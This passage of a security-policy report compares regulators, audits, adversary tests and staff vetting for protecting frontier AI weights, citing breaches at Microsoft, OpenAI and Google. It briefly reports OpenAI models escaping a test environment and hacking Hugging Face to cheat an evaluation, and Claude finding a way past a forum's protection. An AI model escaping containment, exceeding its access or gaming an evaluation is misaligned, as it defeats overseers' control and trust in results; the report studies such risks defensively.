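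T-Mobile's case shows why it is hard to credit a regulator with stopping an attack. In September 2024 the company settled with the FCC over earlier breaches and agreed to spend $15.75 million on better security. Two months later it said it had kept hackers, possibly from Salt Typhoon, away from its customers' sensitive data. But the attack came only weeks after the settlement, so most of the credit probably belongs to work T-Mobile had already done.

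Criminals have also breached companies whose regulators had weak rules or little capacity to check compliance. In May 2021 a ransomware gang got into Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. The Transportation Security Administration, which had overseen pipeline security through voluntary guidelines, issued its first binding order within weeks.

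The second gang spent nine days in the network of Change Healthcare, a medical payments company, before locking its systems in February 2024. The gang took data on about 190 million people. Change was legally required to protect health records, but the rules did not explicitly require multifactor login, and the system the gang used to get in lacked it. Mitch and colleagues report that the regulator's investigative staff had fallen by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while breaches and complaints rose substantially.

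Neither case shows how to stop an intelligence service. But multifactor login is an SL1 measure on RAND's scale, and an intelligence service could also get into a system that a criminal can enter with a password.

### Where the regulator drew a line

The best evidence for a sector regulator comes from nuclear power. Since 2009 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has required plants to protect the digital systems that matter for safety, security and emergency response. Plants usually isolate those systems from the internet. The rule largely leaves out ordinary business systems, such as office email.

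In 2017 Russian hackers broke into the business network of the Wolf Creek nuclear plant in Kansas, according to charges the US Justice Department unsealed in 2022 against three officers of Russia's security service. The group's phishing emails had fooled staff at some of the organisations it targeted. No public evidence shows that the hackers reached the reactor's controls. That would be expected if the NRC's rule worked, but the hackers may only have been scouting.

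Isolating a network protects only the systems and data on it. In December 2014 hackers began to publish reactor designs and manuals that they had stolen from the business network of South Korea's nuclear operator. South Korean prosecutors blamed North Korea. The reactors kept running safely because their controls were isolated from that network. For an AI company, the theft of the weights is itself the disaster, so a nuclear-style isolation rule would help only if it covered the systems that hold them. That is most practical for unreleased models.

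A regulator also has to decide which companies to cover. America's binding cybersecurity standards for electricity apply mainly to the high-voltage grid and largely leave out small local distributors. One such distributor, in Littleton, Massachusetts, had a Chinese state group in its network for more than 300 days and learned of the intrusion in late 2023 when the FBI called. A small AI laboratory below a regulator's threshold could also be infiltrated for months without noticing.

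### Microsoft as the closest match

Microsoft resembles a frontier AI company more closely than a nuclear plant or a government agency does. It is a rich technology company with excellent engineers, it runs a service that has to stay online, and it has no dedicated security regulator. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the digital passes that its email service accepts as proof that a user has logged in. They read email at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary's.

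The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts created by the executive order that followed SolarWinds, investigated the intrusion. It published its findings in April 2024, concluding that the intrusion was preventable and should never have happened.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it by 2021. But it replaced such keys by hand, and stopped after the process caused a large outage. A separate flaw let a key for consumer accounts also work for business and government accounts. The board found that other large cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. It called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and said the company had given security too little priority.

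Staff at the State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion, because the department had paid extra for detailed logs and had written its own alert for unusual mailbox access. Customers on cheaper plans did not have those logs. Microsoft later gave them to more customers at no extra charge, after discussions with CISA. It also automated more of its key management and tied part of its executives' pay to security.

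The board could not compel Microsoft to answer its questions, but its repeated questions still led the company to correct the public record. In September 2023 Microsoft had published a theory of how the hackers got the key. In March 2024 it added a correction saying that it had no evidence for an important part of that theory. The cause of the theft remains unknown. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon.

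An inspector could have caught the old key. "Replace signing keys on schedule" is a prescriptive rule, a list of keys and their dates would have shown whether Microsoft was following it, and competitors had shown that it was practical. On this evidence, a regulator would have helped more than another technical adviser, because the industry already knew what to do. But an ordinary inspection would probably not have revealed that somebody had stolen the key, because discovering the theft took good logs and people looking through them.

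The case also counts against relying on government contracts. Microsoft already had federal authorisations to sell cloud services to agencies, similar to those RAND's SecureAI scheme would require of AI developers. These authorisations covered many controls but still left this gap.

Microsoft's voluntary security improvements did not immediately keep state attackers out. In November 2023, weeks after the company announced a new company-wide security programme, Russian foreign intelligence broke into its systems through an old test account that lacked multifactor authentication. The hackers read senior executives' email and later reached some source code. Microsoft detected the breach itself in January 2024, about seven weeks after it began.

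### Break-ins at AI companies

Bengio and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, nobody had confirmed and publicly documented a theft of model weights. That still appears to be true in early December 2026. The security reviews that Mehta describes found weak defences but did not find that anyone had exploited them.

In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online, about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an early model. Both companies had deliberately given copies to outsiders, so the leaks are weak evidence about whether a foreign state could break in and take a model.

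The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology, but had not got into the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the FBI, partly because its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no government ties. The executives may well have been right, but nobody outside the company could check.

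The break-in by Hacktron, the small Indian firm in the September 2026 report by CBS News, went further. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) describes two safeguards that failed. OpenAI's user forum ran on another organisation's software, which lacked a patch that had been available for about a year, and OpenAI had configured its employee login system badly. The researchers took over an employee's account and reached the company's internal code, which reportedly included "algorithmic secrets".

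Hacktron said it took less than 72 hours to get from its first discovery to OpenAI's code, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*. OpenAI released a fix within 14 hours of hearing from the researchers and paid them a reward. The public learned about the hack in September, almost three months later, when Hacktron published its account. The case shows that three people without a government's resources could reach code that a foreign intelligence service would very much like to see. It does not show that Hacktron could have copied a model, because Deutscher describes access to code and doesn't mention weights.

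AI tools also helped the attackers. A protective feature on OpenAI's forum defeated their first attempt on 23 June, but a new version of Claude, released the next day, quickly found a way past it. An annual inspection on 22 June might reasonably have approved a defence that failed two days later. Rules that name a particular protection will soon be outdated if attackers' tools improve this fast, although a rule requiring available fixes to be installed promptly would have worked well here.

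AI companies now have to consider that an intruder may be an AI model. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on an evaluation.

The absence of a confirmed weight theft is only slightly reassuring. Suppose that before looking at the news, somebody thought there was a 30% chance that a state had stolen a frontier model, and a 20% chance that the public would have heard about such a theft by now. Hearing nothing should lower the first estimate to

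(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70) ≈ 26%.

Both starting figures are invented, but the result depends mainly on the second. A state that steals a model has strong reason to keep the theft secret, and the company may not know about it or may prefer not to disclose it. The lack of reported thefts would be stronger evidence that none had occurred if companies had good monitoring and a duty to report what it found.

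### Why the safer system can look worse

It is tempting to count the breaches under each kind of overseer and choose the one with fewer. But a count includes only the intrusions that somebody has found:

recorded intrusions = actual intrusions × share detected.

Suppose two systems of oversight each suffer ten intrusions, and the first detects eight while the second detects three. The second has the better breach record, although seven intruders remain undetected. At the same detection rate, it could suffer 26 intrusions and still record fewer than eight. A regulator that forces companies to keep better logs and report breaches will therefore make its own figures worse at first.

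The average time that intruders stay is also misleading, because it leaves out intruders who were never found. If a system catches clumsy attackers within a week and never notices the skilled ones, its recorded average will be a week or less.

Governments also tend to regulate industries after something has gone wrong. Mitch and colleagues found that several of the American schemes they studied began after repeated failures, such as power cuts or thefts of payment-card data. A strictly regulated industry may therefore have a long list of breaches because the breaches led to the rules. State attackers also choose their targets. The NSA attracts better attackers than a small-town electricity company, so comparing their raw breach counts would be unfair to the NSA.

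Mitch and colleagues could not rank the schemes by results because they lacked public data on security performance. They also looked mainly at American schemes, so their comparison does not show whether Britain's or France's approach works better.

OPM, the phone companies and Microsoft all lacked protections that were well known at the time and that a regulator could have required. However, no sector regulator appears to have been the first to notice any of the state intrusions described here. Government security agencies, private firms, and the victims or their customers found them, which favours investing in people who actively look for intruders. Public breach records also overrepresent basic failures, because the most skilful intrusions are the least likely to become public.

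An adversary test avoids some of these problems because the testers know how many attacks they made and can count how many the defenders noticed. If different oversight systems ran similar tests and published both numbers, outsiders could compare their detection rates without needing to know how many real thefts went undetected.

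## What audits find and what they miss

Adversary tests are probably the most revealing check on a company's security, but they take months and need scarce experts. Most overseers therefore rely mainly on easier methods: accepting companies' own assurances, reviewing their documents, scanning their systems or sending inspectors. American overseers have tried all four, and later investigations found large gaps in several of them.

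| Method | What happens | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | The company signs a statement that it complies | Gaps the company knows about and admits | Gaps it hasn't noticed or would rather hide |
| Document audit | An auditor reads policies, plans and records | Missing or outdated plans | Whether anybody follows them |
| Automated scan | Software probes systems for known faults | Unpatched software, weak encryption | Unknown flaws, dishonest staff, anything the scanner can't reach |
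| Inspection | Trained staff visit, ask questions and check measures | Measures that exist only on paper | Faults outside the sample or between visits |
| Adversary test | Skilled testers imitate an attacker | Small faults that combine into a way in; slow detection | Routes the testers didn't try; attackers better than they are |

### Contractors who vouched for themselves

The Pentagon shares sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical data on weapons, with thousands of companies. Since the end of 2017, their contracts have required them to follow a list of 110 security requirements from NIST. At first the Pentagon largely took the companies' word that they complied.

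The defence secretary then asked for an independent check, which led to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019). The auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. They dropped 17 because the contract had expired or the company held no controlled unclassified information on its own systems. They found deficiencies at all nine that remained. Contractors lacked multifactor login, used weak passwords, left known flaws unfixed, and failed to protect data on removable media. One contractor left classified information on a commercial cloud service and a webmail server for almost two years.

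Nine companies are too few to give a reliable failure rate, and the auditors did not choose them at random. Still, if half of all contractors had been fully compliant, a random draw of nine would have included at least one compliant contractor 99.8% of the time. The auditors also found that Pentagon offices did not always know which contractors held the information. An AI regulator could similarly fail to know where a company keeps every copy of its weights.

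Self-attestation continued for some years after the audit. A 2020 rule required contracting officers to verify contractors' security, but the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) notes that the rule did not apply to existing contracts. Many contractors complied with the new rule by scoring their own security. In January 2021, MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company, reported a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. An outside consultant told it in 2022 that the true score was −142. The company did not correct its score until June 2023, three months after receiving a federal subpoena, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the government's claims.

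A signed statement has some value because the government can punish a company for lying. But someone has to discover the lie first, and in MORSECORP's case that took an outside assessment.

The Pentagon has since moved towards outside assessment through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. Companies with the least sensitive information still assess themselves. Many of those with more sensitive information need an accredited private assessor, and government assessors check the small group that must withstand the most advanced attackers. The certification began to appear in contracts in November 2025, and the Pentagon scheduled the wider use of private assessors for November 2026, more than seven years after the audit. Some of the audit's advice has not been carried out. The Pentagon's chief information officer objected to requiring 15-character passwords, saying that federal rules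 did not allow it, and a federal website still lists two of the DoD Office of Inspector General's recommendations as open.

### Reading the paperwork

A US law called HIPAA requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to protect patients' records. The Office for Civil Rights, part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), enforces it. According to Mitch and colleagues, the office relied mainly on self-assessment in the early years and rarely did formal audits.

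Most organisations did badly when the HHS Office for Civil Rights began to audit more widely. Its *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020) covers 166 health organisations and 41 of their contractors. The office emailed each one a request for documents and gave it ten working days to reply. It checked compliance with the security rules at 63 of the health organisations and all 41 contractors. Only 14% of these health organisations and 17% of the contractors had adequately analysed the risks to patient data, and 94% of the health organisations and 88% of the contractors had not done enough to reduce those risks.

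Some of the replies were very poor. One organisation sent a document about pharmacy fraud. Others sent policy manuals copied from a template, with no sign that anybody had adapted or used them. Another had written a suitable plan in 2013 but never updated it.

These failure rates probably make the industry look somewhat worse than it was. The office chose risk analysis and risk management partly because its 2012 audits had found problems there. An organisation can also fail a document audit because of poor record-keeping, even if its servers are secure. Of the 56 organisations that responded to their draft results on risk analysis, 20 said they had misunderstood the law or the request. Conversely, an organisation with excellent documents could have passed even if its servers were insecure.

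The audits could not have caught that, because it was outside their scope. The office's checklist had 180 items, and the audits covered at most eight of them, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024). Of those, two concerned security management and none concerned physical or technical safeguards, such as locks and access controls. An AI company could do well in an audit like this without showing that it had restricted access to its weights.

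The office also did little about what it found. It identified serious problems at more than 70 organisations but opened only three follow-up reviews, one of them about security, and did not require any organisation to fix its problems. The office replied that organisations had taken part voluntarily, that requiring fixes might discourage others from taking part, and that the law let organisations pay a penalty instead of agreeing to a repair plan. The inspector general answered that paying a penalty does not excuse an organisation from complying with the law, which seems right.

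Lack of money explains much of this. Between 2010 and 2023, the office's investigative staff fell from 130 to 91, while yearly complaints, including some about civil rights, rose from 11,426 to 46,401, or from about 88 per investigator to about 510. The office carried out no audits between 2017 and mid-2024. Even at its earlier pace of about 100 a year, it would need roughly 10,000 years to audit each of the million or more organisations under the law once.

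A regulator with a dozen AI companies to oversee would not have this problem of scale, but it might still focus on documents because they are easy to check. The health audits did have some value. Half of the organisations that responded on risk analysis accepted the office's advice, and many sent detailed plans for improvement. An audit can help a willing organisation that doesn't know what it is doing wrong, but a company that understands the risk and has decided not to pay for protection is not in that position.

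### Scanners that certified a broken shop

Companies that take card payments must follow security rules set by the card industry. Most online shops prove that they comply by answering a questionnaire and passing regular scans of their website. Only businesses with very large numbers of transactions need a visit from an assessor.

*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) tested the scanners on a fake online shop with 35 deliberate flaws. Six of the flaws, such as storing passwords without encryption, could not be seen from outside. The scanners were supposed to check for the other 29, and the industry's rules required a shop to fix 26 of those before it could be certified. The researchers had six commercial services scan the shop, fixed only what each service required, and repeated the scan until the shop passed.

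The best scanner found 21 of the 29 flaws and the worst found seven. None detected that the shop was sending login details without encryption. All six eventually certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. The strictest left seven in place, and the most lenient left 25.

Besides missing flaws, most of the services excused a serious one they had found. All six noticed that the shop's database was open to the internet, but four certified it anyway, against the industry's guidelines. Two of those four were scanners approved by the industry, which means they had passed a test on a sample site. The study does not establish why the four were so lenient, but one likely reason is that shops choose and pay their scanners. Price was a poor guide to quality, since a service costing $250 a year found 16 flaws and one costing $2,995 found 17.

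Rahaman and colleagues then ran a less intrusive set of 17 checks on 1,203 real websites that took card payments. They found that 86% had at least one fault that should have disqualified them from certification. They assumed most of the sites had passed a scan, because banks require one, but could not confirm this. The most common of these faults, found on 63% of sites, was a missing safeguard against tampering with code loaded from elsewhere, and an attacker would need some effort to exploit it. Only 5% had a database open to the internet.

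Scans would still be worth running at AI companies. A good scanner can run every day and cheaply spot faults like the unpatched forum software that helped Hacktron get into OpenAI. But an outside scan would not reveal that an engineer was taking bribes, or that someone had raised the cap on outgoing traffic.

A regulator could also use Rahaman and colleagues' method to check its auditors. It could ask an AI company to plant a few harmless faults before an audit, and then count how many the auditor reported. An auditor who missed most of them would have to explain why.

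### Inspectors and their rulebooks

Inspectors can check whether a company's security measures match its documents. Under the US chemical-facility programme, about 3,300 high-risk sites had to meet 18 security standards on matters such as theft, access and computer systems. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, describes how inspectors reviewed a site's cybersecurity policies, interviewed staff, and verified that the site had put the agreed measures in place.

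CISA, which ran the programme, said that inspectors had found at least one security gap in more than a third of inspections. But officials told GAO that they had no process for regularly reviewing their decade-old cybersecurity guidance. GAO also criticised the inspectors' cybersecurity training. An inspector with old guidance and patchy training can verify that a site has installed a security measure without realising that attackers have learned to bypass it.

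In July 2023 Congress let the programme's legal authority lapse, and CISA lost the power to enforce the standards. It had been doing about 160 inspections a month, so roughly 1,900 did not happen in the first year. CISA could still advise sites that wanted help. Before the lapse, it had combined a central agency's expertise with a sector regulator's powers, much as ANSSI does in France.

The electricity industry has a more durable arrangement. A team of industry experts drafts each standard, and companies and other interested parties vote on it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can approve the standard or send it back. It can also order the industry's standards body, NERC, to write a standard on a particular subject, but it can't write one itself. Six regional organisations audit the companies, visiting the most important grid operators about every three years.

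When the industry drafts the rules, engineers can follow them, but the drafting takes a long time. In January 2023 FERC ordered a standard that would make companies watch for intruders inside their most important networks. It approved the standard in June 2025, and the main control centres have until 2028 to comply. Mitch and colleagues also cite a 2019 government review, which found that the industry's standards did not fully cover recognised good practice. An auditor who checks a company against an incomplete standard will miss whatever the standard leaves out.

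The maximum penalty is more than $1 million a day for each violation, although actual fines are usually far smaller. In 2019 one group of companies agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations, of which regulators rated 13 as serious risks. Companies report most violations themselves, partly because doing so can reduce the penalty. Self-reporting can reveal faults that an auditor might miss, but only if companies look for them.

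Since 2020, FERC and NERC have kept individual cybersecurity violations secret because the details could help an attacker. They still publish general statistics, but a rise in recorded violations could mean either that security got worse or that companies reported violations more honestly.

Checks can also take so long that people avoid them. FedRAMP, the cloud approval programme, struggled to keep up with applications. According to Mitch and colleagues, some agencies responded to the delays by using unapproved services. In 2025 the agency that runs FedRAMP said it had cut the typical wait for its approval from more than a year to about five weeks, partly through automation. A year would be too long for AI companies, which often replace a model sooner than that. Faster approval solves this problem, but it doesn't show that the reviewers have found the faults that matter. Microsoft, for example,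 had federal approval when Chinese hackers used its old signing key.

### A mock attack on a nuclear plant

US law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to test security at each operating nuclear plant with mock attacks, called "force-on-force" exercises, at least once every three years. A trained team armed with laser training weapons tries to reach equipment whose destruction could cause a meltdown, and the plant's guards try to stop it. A separate shift of guards protects the plant during the exercise. If the exercise exposes a serious weakness, the plant must add extra protection before the inspectors leave.

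In 2025 the NRC carried out 18 of these inspections, which included 33 exercises. It rated the defence effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two. Three more exercises were cancelled. In the 1990s, under an earlier version of the programme, mock attackers exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half of the plants they tested. The rules have changed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but plants that expect a mock attack every few years have good reason to prepare.

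Nuclear plants may prepare too well for mock attacks, because they know the dates weeks in advance. They need this notice for safety, but real attackers would not give it. Critics have also complained that the mock attackers are too weak. Their numbers and weapons must stay within an official description of the threat. Its details are secret, but critics have long argued that it assumes a group smaller than the September 11 hijackers. In 2004, the industry's trade association created a conflict of interest by hiring the security company Wackenhut to supply the attackers. Wackenhut already guarded nearly half of the country's nuclear plants, so its employees would sometimes be testing their own colleagues.

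The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* gives only combined results, so the public learns little about individual plants. The government has told the NRC to revise its oversight to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks", so the exercises may change.

An official description of the threat would be useful for AI, as long as it was realistic. A regulator could require a company to withstand a standard operation by a leading intelligence agency, which is roughly RAND's SL4, and give the testers matching skills, money and time. The nuclear exercises would need some changes, because a raid on a reactor is noisy and lasts minutes, while a theft of weights might be silent and last months. The testers would need months too, and the security staff should not know when they are coming, as in Britain's CBEST tests on banks.

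### Why a clean sample can mislead

Except in an adversary test, somebody usually has to decide which controls to check, because checking them all would take too long. Suppose an AI company has 100 controls, five of them are broken, and an auditor checks 20 at random. The chance that the first broken control is outside the sample is 80 in 100. If it is, the chance for the next one is 79 in 99, and so on. The chance of finding none of the five is therefore

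(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 32%.

So the auditor would miss all five faulty controls and give this company a clean report about one time in three. The chance of finding all five is about 1 in 4,900. The auditor would have to check 45 controls to bring the chance of missing all five below 5%. The health audits looked at no more than eight of 180 items. If nine of the 180 had been faulty, a random sample of eight would have missed all nine about two times in three.

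Random checks are good for estimating how well a company maintains its controls. On average, the auditor in the example finds one broken control in 20, which correctly suggests that 5% are broken. A regulator could use such estimates to decide which companies to visit more often.

A state attacker needs only one way in, however strong a company's controls are on average. It studies the company, looks for the weakest control and tries again when it fails. It can also break controls that were working when the auditor came. For example, if two employees must approve any access to the weights, an auditor may find that the rule works perfectly. But if a foreign agency bribes one of the employees, it only has to deceive or recruit the other.

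An auditor can behave a little more like an attacker by concentrating on the controls closest to the weights. Suppose there are 30 of these controls, including all five broken ones. An auditor who checks 20 at random would miss all five only about 0.2% of the time. But if the broken controls are elsewhere, the auditor will miss every one. Russian hackers got into Microsoft in 2023 through an old test account, which an auditor might easily have left off a list of important systems.

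Annual audits can also miss temporary faults. Suppose a fault lasts 93 days, long enough to copy the one-terabyte model in the earlier example. An inspector who comes once a year on a random day has only about a 25% chance of visiting while the fault exists. The chance is lower if the company knows the date and fixes faults beforehand. Automated monitoring is much better at catching temporary faults, provided that someone reads the alerts.

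A broken control doesn't always let an attacker reach the weights, because a good system has several layers of defense. SL4 calls for four independent ones. Five faults in one layer may do little harm if the other three layers hold, but a single fault in each layer could expose the weights if an attacker can exploit them together. An auditor who checks controls one at a time may not notice the difference. An adversary test can reveal it, because the testers have to get through all the layers.

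Passing an adversary test is only limited evidence of security, though. Testers with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would still fail four times in a row about 6% of the time. A company could therefore pass four quarterly tests and remain quite vulnerable to attackers no better than the testers. An intelligence agency that can carry out more than 100 operations a year can fail many times and keep trying.

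### Which checks suit SL3, SL4 and SL5

At SL3, where the attackers are criminal groups and disgruntled employees, inspections and continuous scans can do most of the checking. Many of the necessary measures are well known, so an inspector can list them and check whether they are working. Private testers should then attack the company at least once a year to find faults the list doesn't cover. A sector regulator can run all of this with its own inspectors and accredited private firms, as long as it checks the firms' work. A central authority has the skills too, but it can inspect only companies that invite it unless the law gives it a right of entry. Self-attestation should serve only as a legal promise that inspectors then verify.

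Those checks are still necessary at SL4, but they are not enough. An inspector can confirm that a company has hardware limits on output and four layers of defence. Testing whether those defences would stop an intelligence agency requires people who know how such agencies work and have enough time to attack as one would. In the US, those people are mostly at the NSA, Cyber Command and CISA. They could run the tests, while a regulator required companies to accept them and fix any weaknesses they found. The Pentagon's contractor scheme already uses government assessors for its top level and private assessors for much of the level below.

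No audit or test can establish that a company has reached SL5. If testers steal the weights, the company has not reached it, but if they fail, a more determined state might still succeed. An overseer should therefore use SL5 tests to look for faults and be wary of issuing certificates. The testers would need secret attack methods and current intelligence, which rules out an ordinary regulator and most private firms. Even France's ANSSI would probably need help from the country's intelligence services to imitate the most capable states.

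Government testers are too scarce to test every AI company this way. If each test lasted eight months, as CISA's test of a federal agency did, testing all twelve AI companies with recent safety frameworks every year would take eight teams working year-round. Testing only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would take two teams.

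## Which overseer can better reduce insider theft

An engineer who steals a company's secrets usually has a valid login and a plausible reason to use it. Auditors look mainly for broken controls, and this engineer may not need to break any. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company leaves sophisticated insiders out of scope. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk, because foreign agents are difficult to catch.

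A company can reduce insider theft by choosing carefully who gets access, limiting what any one person can do, and watching for misuse. The state can help with each of these measures in a different way.

| Measure | Examples | What a state can add | What rules and inspection can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing who gets access | Background checks, repeat checks | Intelligence files, names of suspected foreign agents | Require the checks and their repetition |
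| Limiting what one person can do | Short access lists, two-person approval | Very little | Require the limits and test them |
| Noticing misuse | Logs, alerts, reports from colleagues | Warnings that a foreign service has a source in the company | Require the logs and check that somebody reads them |

An inspector can test limits on access without secret information by asking an employee to try to copy a protected file alone and seeing whether the system blocks the attempt.

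### How a security clearance works

Private companies that handle US government secrets can give only cleared staff access to them. An employee who needs a clearance fills in a long questionnaire about relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and past jobs. Investigators check the answers against records and, for Top Secret access, interview people who know the applicant. An official then weighs the results against 13 published guidelines. Lying on the form is punishable by up to five years in prison.

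This goes well beyond what technology companies usually do. Commercial checks typically cover criminal records and past employment (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, *AI Security Priorities*, 2026), so they miss problems like contact with a foreign intelligence officer or debts that make someone easy to blackmail.

The government used to repeat these investigations every five or ten years. It now relies mainly on continuous vetting, in which computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records, so security officials can learn of an arrest in days instead of years. Cleared employees must also report foreign travel and close foreign contacts.

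The company needs its own approval, called a facility clearance, and can't apply for one itself. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it for work that involves secrets. Officials examine any foreign ownership and clear the senior managers, and the company has to appoint a security officer and run an insider-threat programme. The Pentagon's security agency inspects it afterwards. The clearance system therefore already combines information held by the state with a regulator's inspections, but only for companies that want secret government work.

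Criminal penalties support the system. Disclosing national defence information can bring ten years in prison per count, and passing it to a foreign government can bring a life sentence or death. Commercial model weights generally fall outside those laws, so an engineer who stole them would more likely face charges of trade-secret theft, which carries up to ten years per count, or economic espionage, which carries up to 15.

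### How a nuclear plant decides who may enter

At American nuclear power plants, the operator decides who may enter without an escort, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the rules and inspects. The operator verifies the applicant's identity, work history and credit record, sends fingerprints to the FBI for a criminal-record check, and arranges a psychological assessment. The operator repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years. Plants share their decisions, so someone rejected by one plant can't hide the rejection from another.

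The rules also cover behaviour after hiring. Supervisors and colleagues learn to watch for worrying changes in each other, such as unexplained anger or an unusual interest in restricted areas, and must report them. Staff must report their own arrests. Under separate "fitness for duty" rules, operators limit working hours and test staff for drugs and alcohol. The number of random tests each year equals half the workforce. Operators also review the list of people allowed into the most important areas at least every 31 days.

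An AI regulator could copy much of this without access to any secrets. The monthly review of the access list seems especially useful, because people often keep permissions they no longer need after changing projects. Random drug tests would probably prevent few thefts of weights, and a San Francisco company could lose many engineers over them.

### What evidence there is that vetting works

No public study appears to compare theft rates with and without clearances, or with and without nuclear-style access rules. Vetting may also deter people who expect to fail it from applying, and those people leave no record.

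Pentagon researchers found that most of the known American spies they studied began spying after they were hired, so the first investigation had no disloyalty to detect. This is a good reason to repeat the checks, but repeat checks can also miss a spy for years. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off for more than twenty years before his arrest in 2001.

The nuclear record is hard to apply to AI because the access rules are mainly meant to prevent sabotage, and reactor fuel is much harder to carry away than a file. In 2010 Yemeni forces detained a suspected al-Qaeda member who had passed the checks at several American plants and worked there as a labourer, though nobody has shown that he did any harm. In 2014 somebody at the Doel nuclear plant in Belgium, almost certainly an insider, drained the oil from a turbine and shut down a reactor for about four months. Belgium has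 its own access rules, so this isn't direct evidence against the NRC's, but it shows that a vetted workforce can contain a saboteur whom investigators never publicly identify.

### Snowden, Martin and Teixeira

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii, copied a vast number of secret documents and gave many of them to journalists. The limits on access failed worst, because as a systems administrator he could reach far more than his work required and copy it without a second person's approval. Monitoring also failed, since the Hawaii site reportedly hadn't yet installed the agency's newer software for detecting insiders. Government reviewers later criticised his most recent background investigation as incomplete, though a thorough one might have cleared him anyway.

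After the Snowden leaks, the NSA promised a two-person rule for administrators. In 2016, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency had not fully put two-person controls in place or effectively cut the number of people with special privileges. In the same month as that finding, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, who had been taking secret material home for about twenty years. Agents seized around 50 terabytes of data, not all of it secret, which is about fifty times the size of the one-terabyte model in the earlier examples. The NSA has more expertise than almost any other organization and had strong reason to act after Snowden, but it still needed an outside inspector to point out the gap.

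Jack Teixeira, an airman with a Top Secret clearance, maintained computers for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He posted secret documents in an online chat group for many months before his arrest in April 2023. Supervisors had caught him looking at intelligence he had no need to see and told him to stop, but several did not tell security officials. The Air Force's inspector general concluded that a report from any of them would probably have shortened the leak by months. The government's vetting had also raised possible concerns about him, but these never reached his unit.

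Teixeira received a 15-year sentence in 2024. Continuous vetting alone couldn't have detected his conduct, because it searches records such as arrests and debts, not what somebody reads at work. Behavioural observation is meant to catch this sort of conduct, but it depends on colleagues reporting what they see.

### What Google missed for a year

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to write software for the data centres that train its AI models. The company had many of the usual safeguards. According to the original indictment, the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), it limited sensitive files to staff who needed them, logged certain data transfers, and checked whether employees' badge records matched their login locations. But Ding's job entitled him to see a lot of confidential material.

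In May 2022 Ding began uploading the files to a personal account. A few weeks later, a Chinese start-up offered him the job of chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had uploaded more than 1,000 files, according to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*, and was running a start-up of his own. The department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the stolen secrets as designs for Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, but it doesn't mention model weights.

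Google's monitoring missed the uploads for the whole year. It caught a new batch in December 2023, but Ding told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google didn't find the earlier uploads then. Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer after signing, according to the Justice Department's dates.

Ding resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google learned that he had presented himself as a start-up's chief executive at an investor event in Beijing, and only then searched his past activity and found the rest. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024) reports that Google's cameras also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days when he was in China. The colleague said Ding had asked for this so that he would appear to be at the office.

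A stricter check when Google hired Ding would probably have found nothing, because the other company's job offer came three years later. If he had held a security clearance, he would have had to report his outside jobs and his five months in China, but he was willing to fake his attendance and might have lied about those too. Exposing him did not require an intelligence agency, because he was pitching his company to investors. Google already had the logs it needed, so a rule requiring companies to search a suspect's full history after the first alert might have uncovered the theft three weeks earlier.

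A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) quotes Ding's lawyer telling the jury that "he never used them, he never transferred them".

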